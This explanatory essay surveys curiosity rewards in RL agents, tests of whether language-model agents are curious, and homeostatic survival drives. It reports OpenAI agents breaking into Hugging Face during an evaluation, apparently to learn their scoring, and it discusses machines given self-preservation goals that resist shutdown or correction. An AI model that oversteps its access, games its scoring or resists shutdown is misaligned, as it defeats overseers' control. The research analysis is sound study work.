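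In theory, information gain is a better reward than prediction error because it ignores randomness, but in practice this advantage depends on how information gain is approximated. On one of the Doom tasks, Pathak and colleagues report a score of 100% for their own method and 46% for VIME, which approximates information gain. But the two agents used different learning algorithms, and the VIME result came from another research team, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better.

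### Why learning progress is hard to measure

Real errors are usually less regular than those in the table. Errors on random noise might be 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.8. A program that counts every fall in error as progress would credit the agent with 0.2 twice, for a total of 0.4, not far below the puzzle's 0.6. Averaging over more visits would correct this, but the agent would then take longer to detect that it had stopped learning.

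The table also assumes that the program can group related experiences. A robot that picks up a puzzle sees it from a new angle each time. To measure progress on the puzzle, the program has to recognise all these views as the same object and keep them separate from views of the noisy screen. If it groups the puzzle and the screen together, it will credit the screen with some of the progress on the puzzle.

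Comparing models also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to keep an old copy of the world model and run both the old and current versions on the same experience. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress existed. A year later, Burda and colleagues described the existing methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale up. This is a large part of why the best-known results come from prediction error and novelty, despite the noisy-TV problem.

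Even a perfect measurement of progress could mislead the agent when learning starts slowly. If the agent doesn't improve in its first hundred attempts at a puzzle, the puzzle looks like random noise. A program that rewards only recent progress will then steer the agent away from problems it would have improved at with more practice.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. Csaky gives the standard definition:

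E(s) = max I(A; O | s)

A is a sequence of actions that the agent takes from the state s, and O is what it observes afterwards. I is the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the observation, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When the outcome of every action is certain, the program can calculate empowerment by predicting where each sequence of actions leads, counting the different results, and taking the base-2 logarithm of that count.

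Suppose the cleaning robot can make one of four moves. In the middle of a room, each move gives it a different view, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it is stuck in a cupboard, all four moves leave it with the same view, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. A noisy screen adds nothing to the robot's empowerment, because its actions do not determine what appears on the screen.

An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks positions that leave it many options. This differs from curiosity because a robot in a room it knows perfectly can have high empowerment and nothing left to learn. Csaky expects learning and control to often increase together, but accepts exceptions. For example, a robot can learn to predict the sunrise without gaining any control over it. Some researchers have proposed that an AI should try to increase people's empowerment instead of its own.

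### Playing without a score

In the first well-known demonstrations, agents learned to play video games without any reward for scoring points. The agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on Super Mario Bros. got through more than 30% of the first level on curiosity alone. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the level. It always died at a pit that took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, so it got no sign that there was anything to explore on the other side.

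The large-scale study used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Curious agents that used the same kind of features as Pathak and colleagues outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. When Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking.

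These agents scored well largely because the games reward players for reaching new things. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and also makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, and so harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games to lead players onward in this way. The results are therefore evidence about game design as well as curiosity. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

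The agents also learned to avoid dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Dying sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned them little reward. The agents got no reward for staying alive, even though their behavior looks like a drive to survive. The same formula would have rewarded them for dying if it had led somewhere new.

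In Pong, the researchers made both players curious. Neither player received a reward for winning, and their rallies became so long that the game program malfunctioned and began flashing through background colours.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because a player may need hundreds of correct actions to get from one reward to the next. The player has to explore rooms, collect keys and avoid hazards. Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on the game by rewarding agents with a curiosity bonus as well as the game's points. Their agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for an agent without a bonus. An agent with a bonus for prediction error scored only 400, so a badly chosen curiosity bonus can be worse than none.

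Random network distillation led agents to more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level even when they got no reward for points. But even the agents that were rewarded for points rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The agents immediately got points for opening the easier doors, and the curiosity bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile.

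A bonus of this kind also fades as places become familiar, so the agent may stop returning to a room that leads somewhere it has not explored. The agent called Never Give Up addresses this by multiplying two measures of novelty:

intrinsic reward = novelty within the episode × long-term novelty

The program empties the memory for the first measure at the start of each episode, so a familiar room can earn a bonus once in each episode. The second measure comes from random network distillation and ranges from 5 for something very unfamiliar down to 1, so it never makes the bonus disappear.

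Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted to keep curiosity from permanently influencing the finished player. They trained one network to follow several policies, each with a different β. One policy had β set to zero, so it received no curiosity reward, but it could learn from what the more exploratory policies found. This is a practical alternative to Byrnes's suggestion of switching the drive off partway through training. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where an average human scores about 6,460 and earlier agents had scored nothing without human demonstrations or hand-crafted information.

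Agent57 extended this approach and was the first such agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. Its success was only partly due to curiosity. An agent with no curiosity reward, but with the same kind of program for choosing γ (the weight given to distant rewards), beat the benchmark on 54 games, while Never Give Up beat it on 51. Agent57's success at Skiing came from giving more weight to distant rewards.

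Agent57 also needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to reach the human benchmark on Skiing. Its successor MEME, introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), learned much faster. In the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion.

### Exploring without a curiosity reward

An agent can explore systematically without any intrinsic reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe a method called Go-Explore:

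1. The program keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and the best route to each. It shrinks the screen image so that similar scenes count as one place.
2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
3. It returns the agent there without exploring on the way, for instance by reloading a saved state of the game.
4. The agent explores from there, usually with random actions, and the program adds any new places to the archive.

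When this search has found good routes, the researchers train a policy to imitate them and to cope with random disturbances.

*Go-Explore* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, compares it to switching on the lights in one room of a house, then in the rooms next to it, and so on. Agents with a curiosity bonus can lose track of places they have not finished exploring, or fail to get back to them because they keep trying new actions on the way.

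| Player | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus | 400 |
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with extra information about the game | 1,731,645 |

The extra information included the player's position and the room number, and with it Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent with a bonus based on visit counts never earned the reward, even with 50 times as much experience.

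Go-Explore's biggest advantage is that it can reload a saved state, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a learned policy to find its way back instead of reloading. The results show that novelty can guide a search without being a reward. The search procedure directs the program to new places, so the program behaves curiously without having a curiosity drive.

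### Using language models to guide curiosity

Researchers have started giving language models curiosity bonuses during training. They also use language models to improve other agents' curiosity and to overcome some of the older difficulties.

MAGELLAN, which Gaven and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes learning progress easier to estimate. The agent is a language model that practises goals described in words. It predicts its current chance of success at each goal and compares this with its earlier chance. If the chance has risen from 30% to 50%, its progress is 20 percentage points. Because similar goals have similar descriptions, practice at one also improves the estimates for others, so the agent does not have to try them all. In tests with a large and changing set of goals, MAGELLAN was the only method tested that let the agent master every goal.

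WorldLLM, from Levy and colleagues in the same year, uses curiosity to improve a language model's predictions in a text game about combining objects. The model predicts what will happen using theories written in ordinary language. An agent earns rewards for finding events to which the model gave a low probability, and a second language model uses those events to revise the theories. The predictions improved, and people could read the theories behind them. However, this reward is based on prediction error, so the agent could run into the noisy-TV problem in a world with more randomness.

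SENSEI, which Sancaktar and colleagues also introduced in 2025, is designed to bring the reward closer to what people find interesting. A model that can interpret images picks the more interesting picture from each pair it is shown. The researchers turn these choices into a reward and combine it with one for uncertainty. In simulations, including robotic ones, agents trained this way engaged in more meaningful activities than agents rewarded for uncertainty alone, which often make only simple movements.

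Random network distillation is a successful curiosity reward by most standards, but Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous moments earned a large bonus because they were rare in the agent's experience. The designers wanted the agent to explore, but the formula rewarded it for seeing unfamiliar images, and jumping over the skull produced them. SENSEI's formula is closer to human judgement, but its agent also pursues a score, and it may find scenes that the model rates highly even though a person would find them dull.

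## Are today's language models curious, and can training make them so?

Developers now use language models as agents that work through a task over many steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. An agent fixing a bug in unfamiliar software may open dozens of files and learn a lot about the software. An agent following a fixed routine of opening files would look much the same as a curious one.

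### Five conditions

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) proposes stricter conditions for calling such an agent curious. The conditions come from research on intrinsic reward, a field in which co-author Schmidhuber did some of the earliest work.

1. Predict the environment. The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output do not count.
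2. Update from interaction. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes, and not just because of its earlier training or a document it has looked up.
3. Act to learn. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. Retain the improvement. What it has learned stays available after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once.
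5. Choose what to investigate. It sets its own questions instead of getting them from a person.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone has given it. The last condition applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody has told the agent what is worth finding out.

Suppose an agent has to find out whether heat or moisture makes a new alloy crack. An agent that merely varies its guesses might put a sample in a hot, damp oven. The sample would crack under either theory, so the agent wouldn't learn which is right. A curious agent would work out what each theory predicts for each possible experiment and choose one where the predictions differ, such as a hot, dry oven.

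Amayuelas and colleagues think most current agents are closer to the guesser. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works. Developers can make its answers more varied, have it try many answers and keep the best, or let it retrieve old notes. These methods change what the model reads or how a program picks from its output. Amayuelas and colleagues call the result stochastic exploration, or exploration by chance variation.

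This verdict is based on the designs of well-known systems. Voyager, for example, builds and keeps a library of reusable computer code as it works. But no part of it scores predictions about its surroundings, so it cannot choose actions to improve those predictions. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs and has produced impressive results, but people decide which problem it works on and how to measure success.

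Some systems do better, though none that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss meets all five conditions. They think WorldLLM, the system that revises written theories about a text game, meets the first four. AutoDiscovery, which searches for findings in scientific data, uses a language model to estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment, and rewards the search when that estimate changes a lot. It also chooses which questions to pursue, but only within datasets people supply.

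Their verdict is weaker for an ordinary language model, because its network might contain predictions that nobody can see by reading the design. In such cases they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They propose tests that would not require looking inside:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Ask the agent what an action will do before it acts, and score the answer against the result |
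| Update from interaction | Give the agent some observations, and check that its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not get them |
| Act to learn | Offer actions that are about equally useful for the task, and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when experimenters switch off its intrinsic reward |
| Retain the improvement | Clear the context window but keep the agent's stored notes, and see whether its predictions stay accurate. They should get worse if the notes go too |

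Amayuelas and colleagues have not run these tests. The test of acting to learn would be the most informative, because it can distinguish a curiosity drive from a search for useful information. If the forager who cares only about berries expects the same number over the rest of her life whichever of two patches she chooses, she has no reason to prefer the one that would teach her more, but a forager with a curiosity drive would prefer it. Experimenters could offer a language model this kind of choice today, although most models have no separate intrinsic reward to switch off while they are running.

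The requirement that an agent remember what it learns is harder to justify. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about a noise outside, and get up to look, even though she will soon forget what it was. Gwern argued that memory affects how much an agent gains from its curiosity, but an agent does not seem to need memory to be curious.

### Learning within the context window

A critic could reply that language models do learn while they work. After reading several sentences that use an invented word, a model can often use the word correctly in a new sentence. This is called in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve because of what it has just read, without any change to its weights. Some researchers interpret it as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down the possibilities as it sees more examples. An agent that has read 50 error messages from a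 program may predict the next one better than it could at the start.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the conditions on predicting and updating, but argue that it does not meet the other two. Nothing directs the agent toward the observations it would learn most from, they argue, and the improvement is lost when the text drops out of the context window.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether in-context learning could guide an agent's choices. They kept the weights of an in-context learning model fixed and trained a policy to choose actions that would maximise the model's learning progress. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, this worked only when the actions did not change the environment. An agent can compare its predictions before and after reading a library book, because reading leaves the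 library unchanged. But editing a program changes what the agent will see next, and most agents with tools make such changes all the time.

Russo et al. report a more encouraging result in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to choose each query based on past observations and then name the correct hypothesis. On new tasks, the networks gathered evidence without any change to their weights and did about as well as other methods that adapt their queries to earlier findings.

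The critic is therefore partly right. A network with fixed weights can learn during a task and choose its next question well. But in both experiments the researchers had to train the networks to do this, and Russo's networks gathered evidence to name the right answer, so their searching was instrumental. Neither result shows that a general-purpose language model investigates things when nobody has trained or asked it to.

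### Answers left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something useful that they were not looking for. They took three standard sets of agent tasks and planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In two of the sets, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

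The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had fine-tuned on command-line tasks. They counted an agent as having found the solution if the file name or command appeared on its screen, and as having used it if the agent then referred to it in one of its own commands.

| Set of tasks | Typical task | Found the solution | Used the solution |
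|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Managing files and systems with typed commands | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday jobs such as handling email | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The gap between encountering the solution command and using it was widest on AppWorld, where the command's description appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs and the model called it in 0.5%. A more explicit file name did not help on SWE-Bench, where agents opened "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" slightly less often than "SOLUTION.md".

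These agents could use the solutions when something pointed them out. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37% of runs. That rose to 53% with a message to reflect when it first came across the file, and to 95% with an instruction to find and run it.

Engländer and colleagues say that agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs even under the best conditions, but on Terminal-Bench this is true only of gpt-oss-120b. The other two models used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they found it. The instructions help explain the relatively high figures on Terminal-Bench, because they included a line telling agents to investigate every file they discovered. Without either that line or a general instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23% of runs, so some of what looks like curiosity in these figures is agents following instructions.

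Several other things affected how often the agents used what they found:

- Tools. Giving agents a special tool for editing files improved their success on SWE-Bench but made them less likely to use the solution. With one of the two programs that Engländer and colleagues used to run the agents, the rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 16% to 8%. They suspect that an agent with an editing tool goes straight to editing without looking around first.
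- Reasoning effort. Developers can set how much text gpt-oss-120b writes to itself before acting. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 11% of runs at the lowest setting and 37% at the highest. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.
- Narrow fine-tuning. A version of Command A trained only on AppWorld tasks was better at solving them on the first attempt than one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks (44% against 35%). But over ten attempts at each task, it used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained version.
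- Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. This made almost no difference.

Raising the temperature makes an agent's output more random, but it does not make the agent more likely to look into something strange. This result supports Amayuelas and colleagues' distinction between varying a model's output and investigating.

Engländer and colleagues also tried to train agents to show the missing behaviour. They fine-tuned them on examples that began with a curious step, on tasks where files vanished and came back halfway through, and on tasks where the agent had to recover from misleading steps. None of this training made the agents use planted solutions more often. The researchers suggest that ordinary training teaches agents to look for specific things, because the surroundings rarely conflict with the plan in the expert examples they learn from.

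All three models date from 2025, and stronger models may notice more. But greater ability is not enough. GLM-4.7 solved far more AppWorld tasks without help than gpt-oss-120b did, yet it used the solution command even less often.

These figures are also an imperfect measure of curiosity because an agent that leaves a leaked answer alone could be showing restraint, like an honest student who finds the answer key and doesn't use it. Engländer and colleagues checked for this by having GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where the agents found the solution but didn't use it. No agent's reasoning treated the file as a trap. Agents said they preferred to solve the task themselves in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and tasks. In most of the rest, they never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on.

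Written reasoning can leave things out, but this is fairly good evidence that the agents ignored the planted solutions out of inattention rather than principle. The measure still isn't a good target for training, because rewarding agents for using planted solutions could teach them to cheat. It also counts an agent that opens the file to see what it is the same as one that copies the answer. A better test of curiosity would plant something the agent is clearly allowed to use, such as a note from a colleague explaining that the database has moved.

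### Curiosity as a risk

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, treat curiosity as something that could make an AI dangerous. They define it as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or what the system is allowed to do, and count it as one of five "misaligned motives". The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI systems over people, and sycophancy, or seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.

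The study measured curiosity with two tasks. The first gave models 200 ambiguous requests and recorded how often they asked a clarifying question. The second gave them 150 multiple-choice items in which exploring something unknown meant giving up some safety, and recorded how often they chose to explore. The study tested 13 models: five versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of DeepSeek, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-k2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models generally scored lower on curiosity than on the other four motives.

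The lower scores do not show that curiosity is the weakest of these motives, because each motive had its own tasks and there is no common unit for comparing them. Huang and colleagues also calculate the curiosity score by averaging two tasks that measure very different things. A model that asks for clarification on 60% of the ambiguous requests but never takes a risk in order to explore would score 0.3, the same as a model that never asks but takes the risk 60% of the time.

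A model that asks clarifying questions is usually the better assistant. If someone tells an agent to delete the old files and there are two folders of old files, it should ask which one they mean, because asking keeps the person in control and guessing may destroy something they wanted. Only the multiple-choice items measure the kind of exploration that worries Huang and colleagues, and even there a model may choose to explore because it expects the information to be useful.

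Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B to behave better on these motives. Training on the three where it had scored above 0.3 reduced its average failure rate in simulated dangerous situations from 32% to 25%. Training on all five, which added curiosity and power-seeking, achieved the same reduction but lowered the model's average score on general tests by about 3 points, compared with half a point for training on three.

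Agents sometimes search for information far outside their task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This may have been an instrumental goal. Reinforcement learning rewards agents for scoring well, and knowing how the scoring works would help an agent that has learned to pursue high scores.

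A simulated version of the incident could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could hide the scoring rules behind one barrier and information irrelevant to the score behind another that is equally hard to break. Agents pursuing only a high score should ignore the irrelevant information once they had learned it was useless, while agents with a curiosity drive would sometimes go after it anyway.

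### Rewarding unusual answers

Developers who want a more curious model can try adding a bonus during reinforcement learning, as they have long done for agents that play video games. A 2025 method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE, does this for language models. Amayuelas and colleagues explain that it uses perplexity as a bonus, which measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text:

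perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, and the average covers all the tokens in its answer. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of 0.1. The bonus therefore favours answers the model would not usually give.

A model rewarded for correct answers to mathematical problems may settle on one method early and stop trying others. A bonus for unusual answers keeps it trying alternatives. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such methods can make a system more robust and broaden its search, but they object to calling them curiosity, because the bonus depends only on the model's own words, and the model could earn it without finding out anything about the world.

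The noisy-TV problem could also return in a new form, because a language model can produce its own noise by writing something improbable. A garbled answer has high perplexity too, so the bonus must stay small enough that the model still earns the most reward by answering correctly.

### Training a model to ask questions

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on people's questions. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, did this with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. They collected questions from internet forums in Brazil, Britain and the Philippines, and had GPT-4o write a remark that might naturally have come before each question. They then trained the Llama model to respond to each remark with the matching question.

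To test the result, they gave the model 70 statements that invited a follow-up, such as one about a guest who walked straight into the kitchen at someone's house. The instructions described the model as a curious agent but did not tell it to ask anything. They compared three versions:

| Version of the model | Responses that asked a question |
|---|---|
| Instructions only, with no fine-tuning | 0% |
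| Fine-tuning of all the weights | 20% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 75% |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Borah and colleagues think adapters worked better because they added the habit of asking questions without disturbing the model's general abilities.

The versions that rarely or never asked questions still expressed curiosity. When told about the rituals at Brazilian football matches, the version without fine-tuning called itself "intrigued" but then described them instead of asking about them, and the fully fine-tuned version wrote that it would like to understand them better but asked nothing. A chatbot's statement that it is curious is therefore poor evidence even of curious behaviour.

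Borah and colleagues also found that asking questions improved models' scores on three tests of cultural knowledge. Before answering, a model wrote one or two smaller questions and answered them. When the fine-tuned model wrote the questions, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.1% on one test, from 64.7% to 68.2% on another, and from 48.5% to 56.2% on the third. But the model answered its own questions, so it received no new information. It could also reason for longer than the version that answered immediately, which might explain some or all of the improvement.

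The training clearly changed what the model writes, but as far as anyone can tell, it did not make the model want the answers. The training signal depended only on reproducing a person's question, not on what the model did with the reply.

### When people want to be asked

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined the questions assistants asked in three collections of real chatbot conversations and a fourth in which people had written the assistant's replies. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it explored a gap in understanding, a cause, an assumption or an alternative, as in "What assumptions are you making?" Only 17% to 28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented. Most of the others asked for details of the task, checked what the user meant, or kept the conversation going, as in "Would you like me to continue?"

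Huang and colleagues use almost the opposite definition. They treat a clarifying question as a sign of curiosity, while Borah and colleagues class it as practical. The clarifying question is the better example of curious behaviour, because the assistant needs the answer. Asking people about their assumptions may do more to make them think than to inform the assistant. Borah and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, not a psychological state.

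Users tended to show more curiosity after a chatbot asked them a curiosity-oriented question. In the three collections of chatbot conversations, the proportion of curious replies was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than after a comparable practical question. The researchers did not control which questions the chatbots asked, so users who were already interested in a topic may have prompted both the curious questions and the curious replies. A smaller analysis that followed users for several more turns found no clear lasting effect.

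In a separate experiment, 50 Americans compared three responses to the same message: a direct answer, a practical question, and a curiosity-oriented question. They usually preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking about the topic. Questions were most welcome when the user wanted advice, was doing something creative, or was planning research, and less welcome when the user wanted an explanation.

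Borah and colleagues also used the participants' judgements to sort 93 of the curiosity-oriented questions by usefulness. A useful question had to make people more curious, come at a point where a follow-up made sense, and not feel annoying or unsafe. Eighteen were useful, 39 were not, and the votes were inconclusive for the other 36. Training a model to ask more questions would therefore annoy many people unless the model also learned when to ask. It should simply answer a request for the boiling point of ethanol, but someone wondering whether to leave their job may welcome a question first.

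### Curiosity as part of a model's character

Developers can also train a model toward a personality they have described, which they call character training. In a method Anthropic described in 2024 for its Claude models, the model writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a desired trait. Further training then favours the kind of answer it ranked highly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, includes curiosity.

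Character training may affect a model's behaviour as well as its tone. A model that has learned to respond as a curious person would might also check a surprising result or open an unexplained file, since its training text contains many examples of curious people doing these things. But the training rewards answers that seem curious to whoever ranks them, and sounding interested is often enough. Borah and colleagues' Llama model, for example, used the language of curiosity without the matching behaviour.

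Amayuelas and colleagues' test of whether a model acts in order to learn could show how far character training for curiosity changes a model's behavior. Researchers would give the same tasks to two copies of a model, one with the training and one without. Each task would have two equally good solutions, one of which would reveal more information. If the trained copy chose the more informative solution more often than the untrained copy, even when it had no later use for the information and nobody was likely to read its reasoning, the training would have produced something closer to a drive than to a way of talking.

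## Can a machine be given a drive to survive, and do current models show one?

Engineers can reward a machine for keeping itself in working order, much as they can reward it for exploring. A machine might also protect itself without any such reward, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. It could behave the same way in both cases, so a model that resists shutdown does not necessarily have a drive to survive.

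### Rewarding a return to the set point

The standard way to build a survival drive comes from a theory about animals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set point. Its reward is the fall in that distance:

reward = drive before − drive after

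Suppose an animal eats 4 units of food. If it was 10 units short of its set point, its drive falls from 10 to 6 and it earns a reward of 4. If it was only 2 units short, the meal takes it 2 units past the set point, so its drive is 2 both before and after, and it earns nothing. An agent with this kind of drive can be satisfied, unlike one that maximises a score, which always has a reason to continue. Some researchers therefore see satiable goals as a possible safety measure.

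Food is usually more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and Keramati and Gutkin can account for this by making the drive grow faster than the deficit. If the drive is the square of the deficit, 4 units of food give a reward of 64 at a deficit of 10 (100 − 36) but only 32 at a deficit of 6 (36 − 4).

They also prove that an agent seeking this reward will stay as close to its set point as it can, provided it discounts later rewards. The idea is easiest to see one step at a time. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, the total reward is

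(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which rearranges to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last. The agent could then starve for most of its life without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate before the end.

The theory also explains why animals act before they are in need. Experimenters gave animals a signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response from the homeostatic reward, because warming up in advance kept them closer to the set point over the following hours.

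### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose building machines on this principle. They object that an ordinary AI system pursues someone else's goals, and argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. Their machines would regulate their internal condition and draw on soft robotics, which replaces rigid parts with flexible materials. Man and Damasio expect such machines to work better in varied surroundings and, based on Damasio's theory of consciousness, to have an equivalent of feelings.

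Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a team that included Man and Damasio, argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising emotions or acting them out. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath can also read other people's feelings without sharing them. They conclude that an AI must be both vulnerable and fully empathic to protect human welfare.

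*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from Damasio's university, suggests that developers could have an AI treat certain internal variables as its "health". Undesirable actions would upset the balance of these variables, and good ones would restore it. But developers would have to specify which actions are good, which is the same difficulty they face with any other reward.

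A vulnerable agent also has no obvious reason to care about anyone else. The agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) are vulnerable in that their condition affects their ability to look after themselves. The simplest experiment imitates a study of capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh. One agent has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner, and the partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

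An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions the agent with the food also counts half of its partner's drive as its own. Suppose its own energy is high and its partner's is low. Its expected drive after the next step would be as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| What the agent counts | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own drive only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
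| Its own drive and half of its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

The simulations, run 20 times for each version, gave the results expected from these numbers. Agents that counted only their own drive rarely shared food, and seeing their partner's energy made no difference. Agents that also counted their partner's drive kept both alive for long periods. If they could see the partner's energy, they passed food mainly when the partner needed it. If they couldn't, they passed it constantly as a precaution.

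Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made the agents work out their partner's condition for themselves. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food knew its own energy, so it could learn to read its own expressions and then apply what it had learned to its partner. Sharing developed as its readings improved. The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. People don't show their states the way a robot does, so a robot that learned to recognise the signs of its own low battery would have learned very little about how to recognise grief in a person.

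The experiments therefore give only limited support to the claim about empathy. The agents helped because the researchers had made the partner's need part of their reward. Agents that were vulnerable but lacked this reward let their partners starve. Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that counted only its partner's need, so the results don't show that a helpful machine must have needs of its own. Those needs can even prevent it from helping. If an agent gives its partner's need half the weight of its own, and both are low on energy with only one meal between them, it will feed itself.

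### A reason to resist correction

The main objection to a survival drive is that it gives a machine a reason to resist correction. If a robot behaves badly, its owners may need to switch it off or retrain it, and a robot that values its own survival will count that as a loss. Crable makes the related point that threatening to shut down an AI for misbehaving could encourage it to avoid detection. The objection applies directly to the proposal from Damasio's group, because the vulnerability meant to make a machine care about harm also makes being switched off harmful to it.

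How strong an incentive the machine has to avoid shutdown depends on how its designers score being off. Under the homeostatic formula, if rewards stop at shutdown, an agent at its set point loses nothing because it has no reward left to earn, while a hungry agent loses the reward for its next meal. If the designers instead score a switched-off machine as though its battery were empty, shutdown becomes close to the worst possible outcome for it.

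The food-sharing experiment shows the milder case. The run ended for both agents when the partner stayed low for ten steps, yet agents that counted only their own drive never learned to feed their partners to prolong the run. A reward for self-regulation does not guarantee that an agent will try to survive. But a designer who wants a robot to avoid falling downstairs or running out of battery in the rain will probably penalize damage, and then has to find a way to keep the penalty from applying when the robot is switched off.

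### Survival as a means to an end

A machine built without a drive to survive can still have reason to protect itself, because survival is useful for almost any task, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued. This is the best-known case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a remark that Soares repeats in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

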